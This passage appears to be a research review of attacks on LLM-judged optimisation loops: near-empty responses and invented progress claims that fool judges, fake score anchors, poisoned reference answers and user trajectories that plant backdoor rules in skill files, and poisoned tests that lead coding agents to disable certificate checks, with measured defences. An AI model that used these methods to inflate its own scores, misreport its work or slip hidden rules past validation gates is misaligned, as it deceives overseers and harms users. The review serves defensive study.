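*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can still be fooled when they are given the correct answer and only have to compare the response with it. The test used ten almost empty responses, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a solution but never gives one. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the response, and had to decide whether the response was correct, which it never was.

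Vulnerability to these responses is severe in some widely used open models and much smaller, though still present, in the better commercial ones of 2025. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted the responses 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51.4% and GPT-4o 10.4%. The paper stresses that leading commercial models are also vulnerable, but on this dataset OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1% on average, and at most 3.4% and 4.1% for any single response. On a harder dataset of open-ended reasoning questions, one stock phrase got past o1 10.8% of the time.

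These responses work without a hidden instruction, so optimisation could produce them by chance, without any attacker, and a saboteur who used them would have nothing suspicious to conceal. A script that compares the final answer with the reference answer would reject all ten, so a pipeline has good reason to use one wherever the task allows.

#### Agents that describe their own success

A judge scoring an agent often reads the whole trajectory, including the agent's written reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on 800 trajectories from web tasks in which the researchers rewrote the reasoning but left the agent's actions and the web pages it saw unchanged. The rewriting raised the rate at which judges passed failed tasks by up to 90%. Inventing claims of progress worked better than changing the style.

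The 90% figure is the maximum across the judges and methods in the study, so the typical effect is smaller. But the design isolates the problem well, because nothing the agent did could justify a change in the verdict. *Reward Under Attack* similarly found that models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step gave high marks to answers that merely sounded careful.

#### Scores left in the judge's context

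A number unrelated to the answer can also sway a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight judge models 20 fixed texts to mark from 0 to 5. In one condition, they also told the judges in the prompt that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which they had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower marks on average when the fake history was present. GPT-4.1's marks fell by 0.41 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71. The share of texts that passed fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for Claude. With 185,271 valid evaluations, random variation between calls is not a serious concern. However, there were only 20 texts, and two of the Llama models' marks barely changed.

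This resembles the fake-reward attack, with a judge in place of the optimiser, except that the false score sat in the part of the prompt that holds the pipeline's own records, where a judge has some reason to trust it. All the false scores were low, so the experiment shows that they can lower a judge's score but leaves open whether high ones would raise it. The exact number seemed to matter less than the presence of a failing record, at least in the models that the researchers examined closely. A saboteur might use this to hold back a good candidate. A pipeline could also produce the same effect by accident if it leaves the last round's scores in the judge's prompt.

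### How the text would reach a judge in a pipeline

In most of these experiments the attacker wrote or edited the answer directly, which is realistic for an exam or a public leaderboard, where people submit their own work. In an optimisation pipeline the target model writes the answer, so an attacker has to influence it through something the model reads.

Text that sways the judge could come from the task input. A customer's message can contain text that the model repeats in its reply, or the judge may read the message alongside the reply. The refund classifier can only answer REFUND or OTHER, so its output cannot carry persuasive text, but its judge would still read the customer's message. For an agent, the text can come from a web page or a tool's output.

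If a message in a task inflates the judge's scores, it has a limited effect at the validation gate, because the gate runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks. The message will usually raise both scores, so the comparison hardly changes. It has a greater effect in training rounds, where the optimiser uses the inflated score and any accompanying critique as evidence of what a good answer looks like.

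A candidate prompt is a more dangerous way to falsify scores. If it tells the target model to end every answer by confidently stating that it has checked everything, that statement appears in all of the candidate's answers and none of the incumbent's. A malicious participant could contribute such a prompt to a shared scheme. An optimiser could also find one by itself, since it searches for wording that raises scores, and confident wording can do that.

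Attackers can also target the judge's own instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports on a comparison across five models and four tasks, in which attacks on the judge's system prompt worked better than attacks through submitted text by an average of 15 percentage points. Outsiders normally cannot access that prompt. But some companies, including Dropbox, tune their judges with the same kind of optimiser, so poisoned training data for the judge could change its instructions.

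### Defences for judges

Li and colleagues compared eight defences on machine translation, averaging the results over six language pairs. Without a defence, the attacks they tested succeeded about 60% of the time.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Reduction (percentage points) | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into different tokens | 16.8% | 42.9 | 29.7% |
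| Filter for improbable text, in sections | 21.7% | 38.1 | 40.0% |
| Second model that looks for attacks | 27.3% | 32.4 | 66.7% |
| Filter for improbable text, whole answer | 27.7% | 32.0 | 43.3% |
| Separate format for instructions and answers | 59.8% | 6.5 | 84.1% |
| Markers around the answer | 61.1% | −1.4 | 93.4% |
| Added warning in the instructions | 61.8% | −2.1 | 93.0% |
| Instructions repeated after the answer | 63.8% | −4.1 | 92.2% |

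For the three detectors (the two filters and the second model), the last column gives the share of harmless answers they let through. For the other defences, it measures how closely the judge's scores on clean answers matched its usual scores.

None of these defences is satisfactory. Those that stopped most attacks also disrupted honest evaluation, and the rest stopped almost no attacks. Using a second model worked best on balance, but it blocked a third of harmless answers, which would deprive an optimiser of good examples. The results also varied a lot between language pairs, and Li and colleagues did not test attackers who knew which defence was in place.

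Markers failed here, although they worked fairly well for Zhao and colleagues. The two studies used different models and measures, but the type of attack may also explain the difference. The fake score in a query misleads only if the optimiser treats it as coming from outside the query, and markers correct that mistake. But a judge can recognise that a claim of careful checking is part of the answer and still give credit for it.

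The wording of the judge's prompt greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. Under one attack on translation, the small model Mistral 7B failed to choose the reference answer 37.5% of the time with one common template and 96.3% with another. Li and colleagues then searched for a safer template, changing one component at a time, and reduced the failure rate to 14.2%. Their search was itself a small prompt optimisation loop, using a single attack and a single language pair. The new template also worked on other language pairs and against two further attacks, though one of those attacks still succeeded against Mistral 38.3% of the time.

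Retraining the judge can fix a known weakness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues added 20,000 worthless opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to an existing set of 160,000 training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the near-empty responses on most tests, and at most about 5% on the open-ended reasoning questions. The smaller retrained judge still agreed closely with human markers. The training covered only this kind of response, so it gives little assurance against a fluent but false account of an agent's work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also found that asking a judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, was unreliable and sometimes made the problem worse. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially.

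Extra reasoning did not fix the problem in the other experiments either. In *Gaming the Judge*, better instructions and more computation reduced the judges' errors without eliminating them. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the overall shift in marks, but they tested this on only one combination of model and task.

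A more promising approach is commit-first judging, in which the judge solves the task before it sees the candidate's answer and accepts that answer only if the two match. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which judges accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when they reasoned with the answer in view, and 1.2% when they committed to their own answer first. Gozel also checked eight popular evaluation frameworks and found that none of the 24 relevant default judge settings worked this way. The method needs tasks with an answer that can be matched, which rules out most summaries, and if the judge's own answer is wrong, it rewards candidates that make the same mistake. Gozel's experiments did not include deliberate attempts to inject text, so the method's strength against a real attacker is still unknown.

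*Gaming the Judge* recommends checking the claims in an agent's reasoning against observable evidence. For example, if a refund agent writes that it has returned a customer's money, the payment record will show whether it did, and the agent cannot change that record through what it writes in its reasoning.

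## Can poisoned reference answers plant a hidden rule?

An attacker who cannot access the evaluator may still be able to corrupt its reference answers. In the refund shop, a contractor could label every message containing a certain promotional code as OTHER, even when the customer wants money back. The script that compares labels would work as designed, but its scores would be wrong.

Koh and colleagues tried this kind of attack on SkillOpt and traced the false rule through each step of the loop. In a question-answering task, the optimiser wrote the rule into the skill file in all three runs, and answers produced with the finished skills followed it every time. The same attack failed in all three runs of a spreadsheet task.

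### Two jobs for a reference answer

As with the mislabelled shoe-size request, false training answers make correct outputs look like failures. Here the apparent failures all contain the same promotional code, so the natural fix is a rule that sends messages with that code to OTHER.

SkillOpt doesn't show validation answers to the model that writes the edits, so the model cannot learn a rule from false ones. But if some of them are false in the same way, a candidate that already contains a rule matching those answers scores higher.

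Koh and colleagues tested two conditions. In the basic condition, the attacker adds a trigger to some training tasks and replaces their reference answers with a *payload*, the output the attacker wants. In the stronger condition, the attacker does the same to some validation tasks.

### From a false answer to a working backdoor

A rule has to survive several steps before SkillOpt stores it. The optimiser reads the trajectories in small groups and proposes edits for each group. It then merges the proposals, ranks them by expected usefulness, and keeps only as many as its edit budget allows. In these experiments the budget fell from four edits to two over a run. SkillOpt applies the remaining edits together as one candidate, which goes to the validation gate. Koh and colleagues checked the saved files for the rule at eight stages.

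| Stage | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Recognised | The optimiser notices the link between trigger and payload |
| Proposed | An edit states the rule exactly, including the payload |
| Merged | The edit survives when the optimiser combines proposals |
| Ranked | The edit is among those that fit the budget |
| Placed in a candidate | The edit appears in the new skill file |
| Accepted | The candidate beats the incumbent on the validation set |
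| Retained | The rule is still in the skill file when the run ends |
| Activated | The finished skill produces the payload on new inputs with the trigger, and not on clean ones |

The word "exactly" matters in the second row because the optimiser often kept the trigger but omitted the payload. A rule that tells the model to respect verification markers without specifying the response is useless to the attacker. Koh and colleagues counted such a rule as "recognised only".

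### Short answers: the rule survived every stage

The question-answering task used SearchQA, a set of trivia questions with search-engine snippets. Each of the three runs used a different random selection of the data: 400 training questions, 120 of them (30%) poisoned, plus 100 clean validation questions and 200 test questions. The trigger was a short tag in front of the question, and the payload was a fixed phrase in place of the real answer. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the target model and the optimiser.

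The researchers froze each finished skill and ran it on five versions of the test questions. The first four result columns show how often the payload appeared, and every figure is out of 200.

| Run | Trained trigger | Two similar tags | Unrelated tag | No trigger | Correct answers without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 106 and 131 | 0 | 0 | 174 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 174 |
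| 3 | 200 | 200 and 200 | 0 | 0 | 173 |

The backdoor worked perfectly on the trained trigger, but the attacker had little control over what else would set it off. The optimiser wrote a rule about the exact tag in run 2, and one covering a family of tags in run 3, including some that never appeared in training. When the researchers moved each rule into the same otherwise clean skill, it fired on roughly the same tags as before, so the differences came mostly from the rule's wording. A broad rule is probably easier to discover by accident.

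Deleting the rule from run 1's skill reduced payloads from 200 to 0 and left the clean score at 174. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the payloads, and it means the repair is easy once somebody has found the rule.

Ordinary testing does little to reveal the hidden rule. Koh and colleagues had an unpoisoned run on the same data only for run 1. In the optimiser's own test, the poisoned skill answered 169 of 200 clean questions correctly and the unpoisoned skill answered 171. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about seven questions, so a gap of two could easily be due to chance. The comparison can't rule out a modest loss of accuracy, but the result would give an operator no reason to worry. In the separate test of the frozen skills, the starting skill got 156 clean questions right and the poisoned one got 174, so the run would look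 like a success to the operator.

A larger held-out test would not have helped unless it contained the trigger. Retraining a model's weights on poisoned data can also improve its benchmark score while planting a backdoor, as Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in all 30 configurations they tried in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*.

Reading the skill file is more promising, because the three finished files were between 629 and 1,562 words long and contained the rule in plain English. Yang and colleagues argue that a specialist can read and check a SkillOpt file in minutes. A careful reader would probably question an instruction to ignore the question and return a set phrase, but in these files it looked like a convention of the benchmark, so a busy reviewer might accept it. Koh and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would catch it.

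The optimiser is less likely to remove the rule by itself. In runs 1 and 3, the rule was in a protected section of the file that SkillOpt's ordinary edits cannot change. SkillOpt uses this section for lessons drawn from comparing one full pass over the training data with the next, and it protects false lessons as well as true ones. Operators have good reason to keep the section, because when Yang and colleagues removed both it and the optimiser's private notes, the score on their spreadsheet benchmark fell from 77.5% to 55.0%.

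#### How much poison did it take?

Someone who supplies 30% of the training questions is a major contributor, so Koh and colleagues also tested smaller shares. They ran 16 combinations of training-set size (50 to 400 questions) and poisoned share (about 5% to 30%), once each, with clean validation answers. An exact rule was accepted in 12 of the 16 runs, including all eight with a poisoned share of 20% or more.

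When fewer than 20% of the questions were poisoned, the results were erratic. The attack succeeded with 10 poisoned questions out of 200 and with 5 out of 50, but failed with 20 out of 200. More poisoned examples give the optimiser more opportunities to detect the pattern, but chance also affects what it writes and which other edits go into the same candidate. An operator could not use these figures to set a safe limit on how much data one contributor supplies.

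The choice of payload also mattered. In the main experiment, the payload shared a word with the trigger, which made the link look meaningful. The researchers also tried three other trigger and payload combinations, each with an unrelated code as the payload, and ran each three times. Only one of those nine runs clearly ended with a rule that still specified the payload. In most of the others, the optimiser kept a vague instruction about the trigger and dropped the code. However, an unrelated payload did survive in one run with poisoned validation answers, and the finished skill then produced it on all 200 triggered questions.

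### How a useless rule passes a strict gate

The validation questions in the main experiment were all clean, so producing the payload could not raise the validation score. SkillOpt's gate also rejects ties, so an edit that added just the hidden rule should have passed only by chance.

It got in the same way as the gift-card rule in the refund example, because SkillOpt accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. Let $P$ be the current skill, $B$ the backdoor rule and $C$ a useful edit in the same candidate. Because $B$ does almost nothing on clean questions,

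$$S_V(P+B+C) - S_V(P) \approx S_V(P+C) - S_V(P).$$

If $C$ raises the score, the gate accepts both edits. Koh and colleagues call this the carrier effect.

The researchers took 40 clean questions that the starting skill answered inconsistently and scored each combination ten times. The useful edit taught the model to identify what kind of answer each question required and to give the shortest one that the snippets supported. Some incidental wording in the backdoor rule slightly affected ordinary answers, so the researchers removed it. A candidate had to score more than 0.175 to pass.

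| Skill | Average score | Times it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting skill | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 |
| With the backdoor rule | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 |
| With the useful edit | 0.3725 | 10 of 10 |
| With both | 0.3775 | 10 of 10 |

The useful edit raised the score by about eight questions, and adding the backdoor rule raised it by another fifth of a question, which is no more than noise. The researchers chose these 40 questions to make the useful edit's effect visible, so the size of the jump is not typical. When they repeated the comparison with useful edits from a real optimisation run, the average rose only from 0.1875 to 0.2325, but the candidate passed nine times out of ten instead of five.

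The first two rows show that a hidden rule can also get in without a carrier. The unchanged starting skill beat the threshold three times in ten because the model's answers varied between attempts. That rate would be lower on questions the model answers more consistently.

The carrier effect is a counterexample to Yang and colleagues' claim that the strict gate stops the deployed skill from drifting silently. SkillOpt does log every edit it applies, which would help an investigator trace the rule afterwards. Koh and colleagues suggest testing edits separately before accepting them, but did not try it.

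### When the validation answers are poisoned too

A run can end before a carrier appears. In one run with 100 training questions, ten of them poisoned, the optimiser repeatedly produced candidates with the exact rule, but none beat the incumbent on clean validation questions. The researchers then did three more runs with the same amount of training poison, but also poisoned 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 validation answers. In all three, SkillOpt accepted the rule and kept it.

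In the run with ten poisoned validation answers, a candidate that scored 77 replaced an incumbent that scored 70. The study breaks down the candidate's score but gives only the incumbent's total. The scores below assume that the incumbent answered none of the poisoned questions as the attacker wanted.

| | Poisoned questions (10) | Clean questions (90) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0 | 70 | 70 |
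| Candidate | 10 | 67 | 77 |

On the clean questions alone, the incumbent led by 70 to 67 (77.8% to 74.4%), so the gate would have rejected the candidate. The ten false answers turned the candidate's three-question deficit into a seven-question lead. This assumes that the incumbent matched none of the false answers, which is reasonable because nothing in a skill without the rule calls for the attacker's phrase. The candidate would have been better on the clean questions only if the incumbent had matched at least four of the false answers.

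A three-question gap could easily be chance, so the new skill may not have been worse at trivia. But the gate recorded a clear improvement when the real evidence weakly suggested a decline.

The final validation scores did not reveal the poisoning. The best skill scored 80 with clean validation answers, and 76, 77 and 80 with 5, 10 and 20 poisoned ones. The initial skill's score fell from 67 to 61, 57 and 50 as the number of poisoned answers increased, because it could not be expected to give the attacker's answers. But an operator with only one dataset would have nothing to compare these starting scores with, and might conclude that the questions were hard.

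The experiment shows that poisoned validation answers can get a rule accepted, but one run at each level is too few to estimate how much each extra false answer improves the attacker's chances. The problem can also arise without a trigger. *Practice Makes Unsafe* describes a set-up in which SkillOpt's judge gives credit for completing malicious tasks, so an edit that helps with those tasks can become part of the permanent skill.

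### Spreadsheets: two obstacles

SpreadsheetBench asks an agent to edit a workbook according to written instructions. Here the payload was writing a fixed phrase in a particular cell, and the agent still had to complete the real task. Koh and colleagues poisoned 20 of the 80 training tasks and tested each finished skill on 40 workbooks with the trigger and 40 without.

The attack produced no payloads in 120 triggered tests across three runs. A comparison attack that poisoned the agent's trajectories through the task instructions but left the reference answers clean also produced none. Poisoning ten of the 40 validation tasks did not help the optimiser retain an exact rule either, though the researchers did not run the final test on those skills.

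The failed attack may still have reduced performance on clean tasks. Skills from the poisoned runs completed 76 of 120 clean tasks, compared with 88 for skills from the unpoisoned runs. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance, and Koh and colleagues do not treat it as a reliable difference.

The optimiser didn't write down the rule, even though it had the evidence to do so. The trigger, the phrase and the cell address were all present in each of the 144 groups of trajectories in which the researchers expected to find them.

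The first obstacle was an instruction in SkillOpt's prompt that tells the optimiser to make general edits and not to hardcode details such as cell addresses or expected values. With this instruction in place, the optimiser proposed no exact rule for any of three sample groups. The researchers then changed only that instruction, allowing the optimiser to keep details that recurred across several workbooks, and the optimiser proposed an exact rule for all three groups.

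The edit budget was the second obstacle. With the changed instruction, the optimiser proposed the exact rule at every step in two of the runs, but the ranking stage removed it every time. In the third run, the optimiser sometimes proposed so few edits that SkillOpt skipped the ranking, and the rule entered the skill. That run's finished skill produced the payload in 32 of 40 triggered workbooks and none of the 40 clean ones. In 21 cases it also completed the original task. Deleting the rule reduced the payloads to zero.

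To confirm that ranking was the obstacle, the researchers put a removed edit back into a candidate from one of the two blocked runs. The restored candidate scored 28 out of 40 on validation, against 18 for the current skill, and satisfied the attacker's requirement on all ten poisoned validation tasks. In the other blocked run, raising the edit budget from two to three at a single step produced a candidate that contained the rule and scored 24 against 18. These experiments altered SkillOpt, so Koh and colleagues rightly do not count them as successful attacks.

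Neither obstacle is a dependable defence. SkillOpt calls for general edits to avoid overfitting, but an operator might relax that instruction so that a skill can store a real cell address. An operator who looked only at accuracy could also reasonably choose a large edit budget rather than a small one, since Yang and colleagues tried budgets from one to 16 edits and found no consistent drop in accuracy at the larger sizes.

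The study can't support the conclusion that complicated tasks are harder to poison than simple questions. The SearchQA runs had 40 update steps with the protected section on, while the spreadsheet runs had eight steps with it off. Only the spreadsheet version of the prompt named cell addresses as something to leave out. Any of these differences might explain part of the result.

The researchers also nearly reported a false success. In an early test, some spreadsheet skills seemed to activate, but the agent had opened experiment files that contained the attacker's target. When the researchers repeated the test in an isolated workspace, the activations disappeared.

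### Do other optimisers and models behave the same way?

Koh and colleagues tested one optimiser and one closed model, and their finding of full natural success under repeated runs comes from one pairing of trigger and payload. They have not released their code or run files, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the weakness extends beyond SkillOpt, although neither isolates the effect of reference answers as cleanly.

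Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* that at first seem to contradict the negative spreadsheet result. They used the open model Kimi-K2.5 and added 20 poisoned tasks to 40 clean ones from the same benchmark. Against a method called SkillOpt, their attack worked on 100% of triggered test tasks, averaged over three runs, and an existing fixed-recipe attack worked on 97.3%. Accuracy on clean tasks was 76.0% without poison, 71.7% with their attack and 74.7% with the existing one.

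The two experiments differ in important ways. Lin, Wu and colleagues' attacker described the desired behaviour in the task instructions and left the reference answers correct, so the target model demonstrated the behaviour during training. They also credit the name SkillOpt to a paper other than Yang and colleagues', and their version accepts a candidate that ties with the incumbent. A hidden rule that has no effect on clean tasks would need a carrier or some luck to pass Yang and colleagues' gate, but it can pass a gate that accepts ties. Lin, Wu and colleagues' result doesn't refute Koh and colleagues' finding, but it shows that spreadsheet tasks offer no protection in themselves.

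Lin, Wu and colleagues also tested false reference answers, using questions about Wikipedia tables and an optimiser called A-Evolve. They wanted the agent to give plausible wrong answers whenever the trigger appeared. With the trigger, Kimi-K2.5 gave wrong answers to 80.0% of the questions it answered correctly without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.1%. When the optimiser was Trace2Skill, the figure for Kimi-K2.5 was only 34.0%. With A-Evolve, both models' clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the unpoisoned level.

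A wrong number in a report is harder to notice than an odd phrase, so this payload is arguably more worrying than Koh and colleagues'. But the attacker was also stronger, because they could see the training tasks, rehearse on a copy of the system, and state the false rule in the poisoned tasks' instructions as well as use it in the answers. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the false answers from that of the instructions.

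In coding, the equivalent of a reference answer is a test that a program must pass. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, poisoned the tests given to coding agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions while the model's weights stay fixed. The tasks involved fetching web pages from servers with untrusted security certificates, so a program could pass only if it turned off the certificate check. The researchers then gave the agents ordinary tasks with valid certificates and no secret trigger. With a system called Hyperagents and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 30 solutions turned off the check in each of two poisoned runs, and none did in the two clean runs.

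Roesner and Kohno's early attacks on another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, failed because its standard prompt asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, an obstacle similar to the first one in the spreadsheet case. After they changed the prompt to encourage reusable code, the attack worked on all 30 solutions in both runs with the model Qwen3.5-397B. With gpt-oss-120b, one run produced an unsafe tool, but the attack failed at the activation stage because the agent never used the tool on the new tasks.

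They also ran one of the poisoned Qwen agents through more rounds on clean tasks to see whether it would stop turning off the certificate check. Its behaviour hardly changed. The check was still turned off in 28 of 30 solutions, because the clean tests did not penalise this. Further rounds on tests that did penalise it reduced the number to eight.

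## Can ordinary users or fellow participants poison the loop?

A contractor who plants false reference answers needs some role in building the dataset. Ordinary customers have no such role, but the optimiser may learn from their sessions. Participants in shared prompt optimisation submit prompt text directly. Experiments from 2026 show that both groups can get bad instructions into the stored text. The reported success rates vary greatly, partly because the researchers gave their attackers different powers and defined success differently.

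### From a query to a stored rule

Suppose the shop replaces its classifier with an agent that issues refunds, and every night an optimiser reads the finished sessions and updates the agent's skill. A customer cannot edit the skill or the session records, but their messages influence what the agent does, and the records contain whatever it did. If a message persuades the agent to take an extra step and the refund still goes through, the record shows a successful refund that included the step. After several such records, the optimiser may add the step to the skill as part of every refund. The agent will then treat it as one of its own instructions.

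Chen and colleagues name three conditions for this kind of poisoning to work. The poisoned records have to get past any filters, the optimiser has to attribute the good result to the extra step in those records, and the step has to remain after the optimiser condenses many records into a short file. They regard the second condition as the main obstacle, because an optimiser should ignore an odd step that appears only once.

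A rule in a skill file is harmful only if the agent loads the skill for a later task, follows the rule, and does damage as a result. The main studies tracked this sequence to different points. Chen and colleagues checked only whether the rule was in the file, while Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPoison*, counted later answers that became wrong.

| Study | What the attacker supplied | Poisoned share | What counted as success | Result |
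|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Edited session records | 3 of 30 records | The new skill contained the attacker's behaviour | 546 of 600 runs |
| *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* | Queries | 20 of 40 records | The agent solved a task containing the trigger and also took the attacker's extra action | 46% to 71%, depending on the model and optimiser |
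| Ying and colleagues | Poisoned trajectories | 305 of 356 skills in the library | The system picked a skill that the detectors flagged | 18 of 32 tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | A selection of genuine successful records, with added notes | All 15 records | A previously correct answer became wrong in the intended way | 18% to 96% with the main model |

### Getting the rule into the skill

Chen and colleagues report the highest success rate with a small share of poisoned data. Their main target was SkillClaw, a system that collects sessions from many users and has a model revise a shared skill. They tried to add one of four behaviours to a spreadsheet skill: sending credentials to an outsider, deleting source files, fetching software packages from a different source, or turning off safety checks. The records used harmless stand-ins, and the researchers never ran any of the actions.

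With three poisoned records among 30, the behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 runs (91%). When GPT-5.4 wrote the skill, it included the behaviour in 70 of 100 runs, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B each included it in all 100. GPT-5.4 accepted the changed package source least often, in 7 of 25 runs.

In a test with one behaviour and one model, the number of poisoned records mattered more than their share of the batch. One poisoned record among 30 worked in 5 of 25 runs, two worked in 21 and three worked in all 25. Three records among 100 still worked in 22 of 25 runs, although they made up about the same share of the batch as one in 30 (3%). Limiting each user to a small percentage of a large batch may therefore give little protection.

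The optimiser was also more likely to add the behaviour to the skill when the records presented it as the reason the task succeeded. It did so in all 25 runs, compared with 8 of 25 when the records merely contained the behaviour at one point.

A second system, Trace2Skill, was less vulnerable: attacks succeeded in 369 of 600 runs (61.5%). It has separate models analyse individual records before another stage merges their lessons. In this experiment it learned from failed tasks, so the attacker had to present the behaviour as the missing fix. Turning off safety checks rarely looks like a plausible fix for a broken spreadsheet, and attacks promoting that behaviour succeeded in only 28 of 150 runs. In SkillClaw, where the same behaviour could pass as ordinary workflow advice, they succeeded in 146 of 150.

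These rates probably overstate what a customer could achieve, because the researchers edited the poisoned records themselves. That is realistic if users run the agent on their own machines and upload the sessions, but a customer chatting with a hosted agent would have to get the agent to produce such records. The researchers also left SkillClaw's optional checks on session quality and new skills switched off.

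Chen and colleagues piloted a defence that accepts a new pattern only if at least three separate users support it. It blocked all 25 poisoned updates that came from a single source and accepted the one honest update they tried. An attacker with several convincing fake accounts might still get through.

### Following the rule on later tasks

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* studies a weaker attacker, who can only submit queries, and follows the attack further. The queries contain examples from which the agent can infer when to take an extra action, along with a request to state the rule before acting. The attacker repeats the same rule across many different tasks, which makes it look like general knowledge. The extra action was harmless, such as adding a reference code after an answer or writing it into a spreadsheet cell.

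The researchers attacked SkillOpt and Trace2Skill with four models on three benchmarks. They tested each finished skill on 20 new tasks with the trigger and 20 without, and repeated everything with three random seeds. Averaged over the benchmarks, the attack on SkillOpt succeeded 45.6% of the time with Qwen3-VL and about 70% with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. With Trace2Skill, the rate was 70.6% for GPT-5.5 but only 46.7% for GPT-5.4.

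These percentages understate how reliably the agent followed the hidden rule, because a success also required solving the original task correctly. With SkillOpt and Qwen3-VL, the agent solved 50.0% of the tasks that contained the trigger, and in 45.6% it both solved the task and took the extra action. It therefore followed the rule in about 91% of the tasks it solved. Writing the rule directly into the skill file raised the success rate only to 51.7%.

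Few customers could supply half of an optimiser's records, but the attack also worked with fewer. It succeeded 39.4% of the time when five of the 40 records were poisoned, compared with 51.7% when 20 were. The rate fell to 37.8% when all 40 contained the trigger, probably because the records no longer included ordinary tasks on which the optimiser had to withhold the action. The exact differences deserve some caution, because apparently the same configuration with 20 poisoned records scored only 45.6% in the main results.

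The rule also persisted through five further rounds of learning from clean records, with the success rate staying between 42.2% and 46.7%. Using versions of OpenAI's open models built for safety classification made no consistent difference. The rate fell from 53.9% to 43.3% with the 20-billion-parameter model and rose from 47.8% to 51.7% with the 120-billion-parameter one.

Another customer is at risk only if the trigger appears in that customer's task. In the experiment, the researchers put the trigger there themselves. A real attacker would have to choose a phrase that other people already use, or find a way to plant the trigger in their files. The behaviours that Chen and colleagues tested have no secret trigger, so they could affect anyone who uses the skill.

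Ying and colleagues examined whether a system would choose a poisoned skill from a library. SkillX did so on 18 of 32 tasks related to the attack and 3 of 15 unrelated tasks, but 86% of its library came from poisoned trajectories, so even a random choice would usually have been a bad one. Anything2Skill's rate was 89.2%, but all 30 skills in its library came from poisoned records, and it retrieved a malicious skill for 95% of harmless tasks. Neither test measured how often an agent would pick one bad skill from hundreds of good ones.

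The finding that most attacks survive the deletion of the poisoned records also rests on few cases. Of 25 test tasks, ten triggered a flagged skill before the deletion and eight did afterwards, so the 80% figure is a rough estimate. The mechanism is hardly in doubt, since SkillX stores skills separately from records.

Ying and colleagues had the model write code for six tasks to see whether a chosen skill would lead to harmful actions. The code contained dangerous calls in three of the four poisoned tasks and in neither of the two clean ones. They did not run the code against any live service.

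### How a summary hides the warning signs

An operator who scans the skill file for these attacks will miss much of the evidence, because the optimiser has already removed it. The raw record may contain a strange request and the agent's response to it, but the optimiser turns these into a short procedure with a sensible title, written in its usual neutral style.

In Ying and colleagues' main test, a language model judge flagged 64 of 65 poisoned trajectories (98.5%) as malicious, but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that SkillX extracted from them. A search for risky patterns matched 44.6% of the trajectories and 11.0% of the skills.

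The comparison exaggerates the effect, because SkillX produced about four skills per trajectory and some may have been harmless. If one skill in four contained the bad action, a perfect judge would flag only 25% of the skills.

A smaller test on Anything2Skill avoids this problem because the judge assessed the same 30 skills each time. It flagged 14 when given only their content and 8 when also given their names and descriptions. With samples of 30 SkillX skills, it flagged 11 and 3. A harmless-sounding description apparently made the judge less likely to flag similar content, so a scanner should probably assess the procedure separately from its description.

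Rewording also defeats filters that look for fixed phrases. Ying and colleagues wrote 16 patterns to catch risky actions by agents using SkillX. When they applied them to Anything2Skill, 85% of the test tasks still triggered risky actions, because its skills described similar actions in different words. Expanding the list to 54 patterns reduced this to 20%, but the researchers chose the additions after seeing what the first list had missed.

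Adding a second defence can make things worse. On 15 SkillX tasks, the monitor alone stopped every trigger. When the researchers also screened new skills before storing them, triggers got through on two tasks. The screening had removed some skills, so the system chose others, and the monitor had no patterns for the actions those led to. This explanation is plausible, but with only 15 tasks the result could be due to chance.

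### Correct examples that teach a wrong rule

Scanning the raw records works only if they contain something wrong. Suppose the shop asks for a photo of damaged goods but waives this for spoiled food. If most refund requests in a batch are for spoiled food, the optimiser might write an incorrect rule that refunds do not require a photo. Scanning would not catch this, because every session in the batch followed the shop's policy.

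Zhang and colleagues built an attack from this kind of mistake. They selected successful records in which a habit happened to help, and added notes that credited the habit with the success. The tasks came from HANS, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, PAWS, which tests whether two sentences mean the same, and DS1000, a set of coding problems. On HANS, the habit was to assume that a statement was true because it matched a fragment of a sentence.

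| Test | Optimiser | Accuracy with clean records | Accuracy after the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | AutoSkill | 94.0% | 24.0% | 73.7% |
| HANS | Trace2Skill | 92.0% | 13.0% | 71.1% |
| PAWS | AutoSkill | 80.0% | 57.6% | 17.9% |
| PAWS | Trace2Skill | 78.6% | 3.8% | 95.7% |
| DS1000 | AutoSkill | 53.6% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| DS1000 | Trace2Skill | 53.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% |

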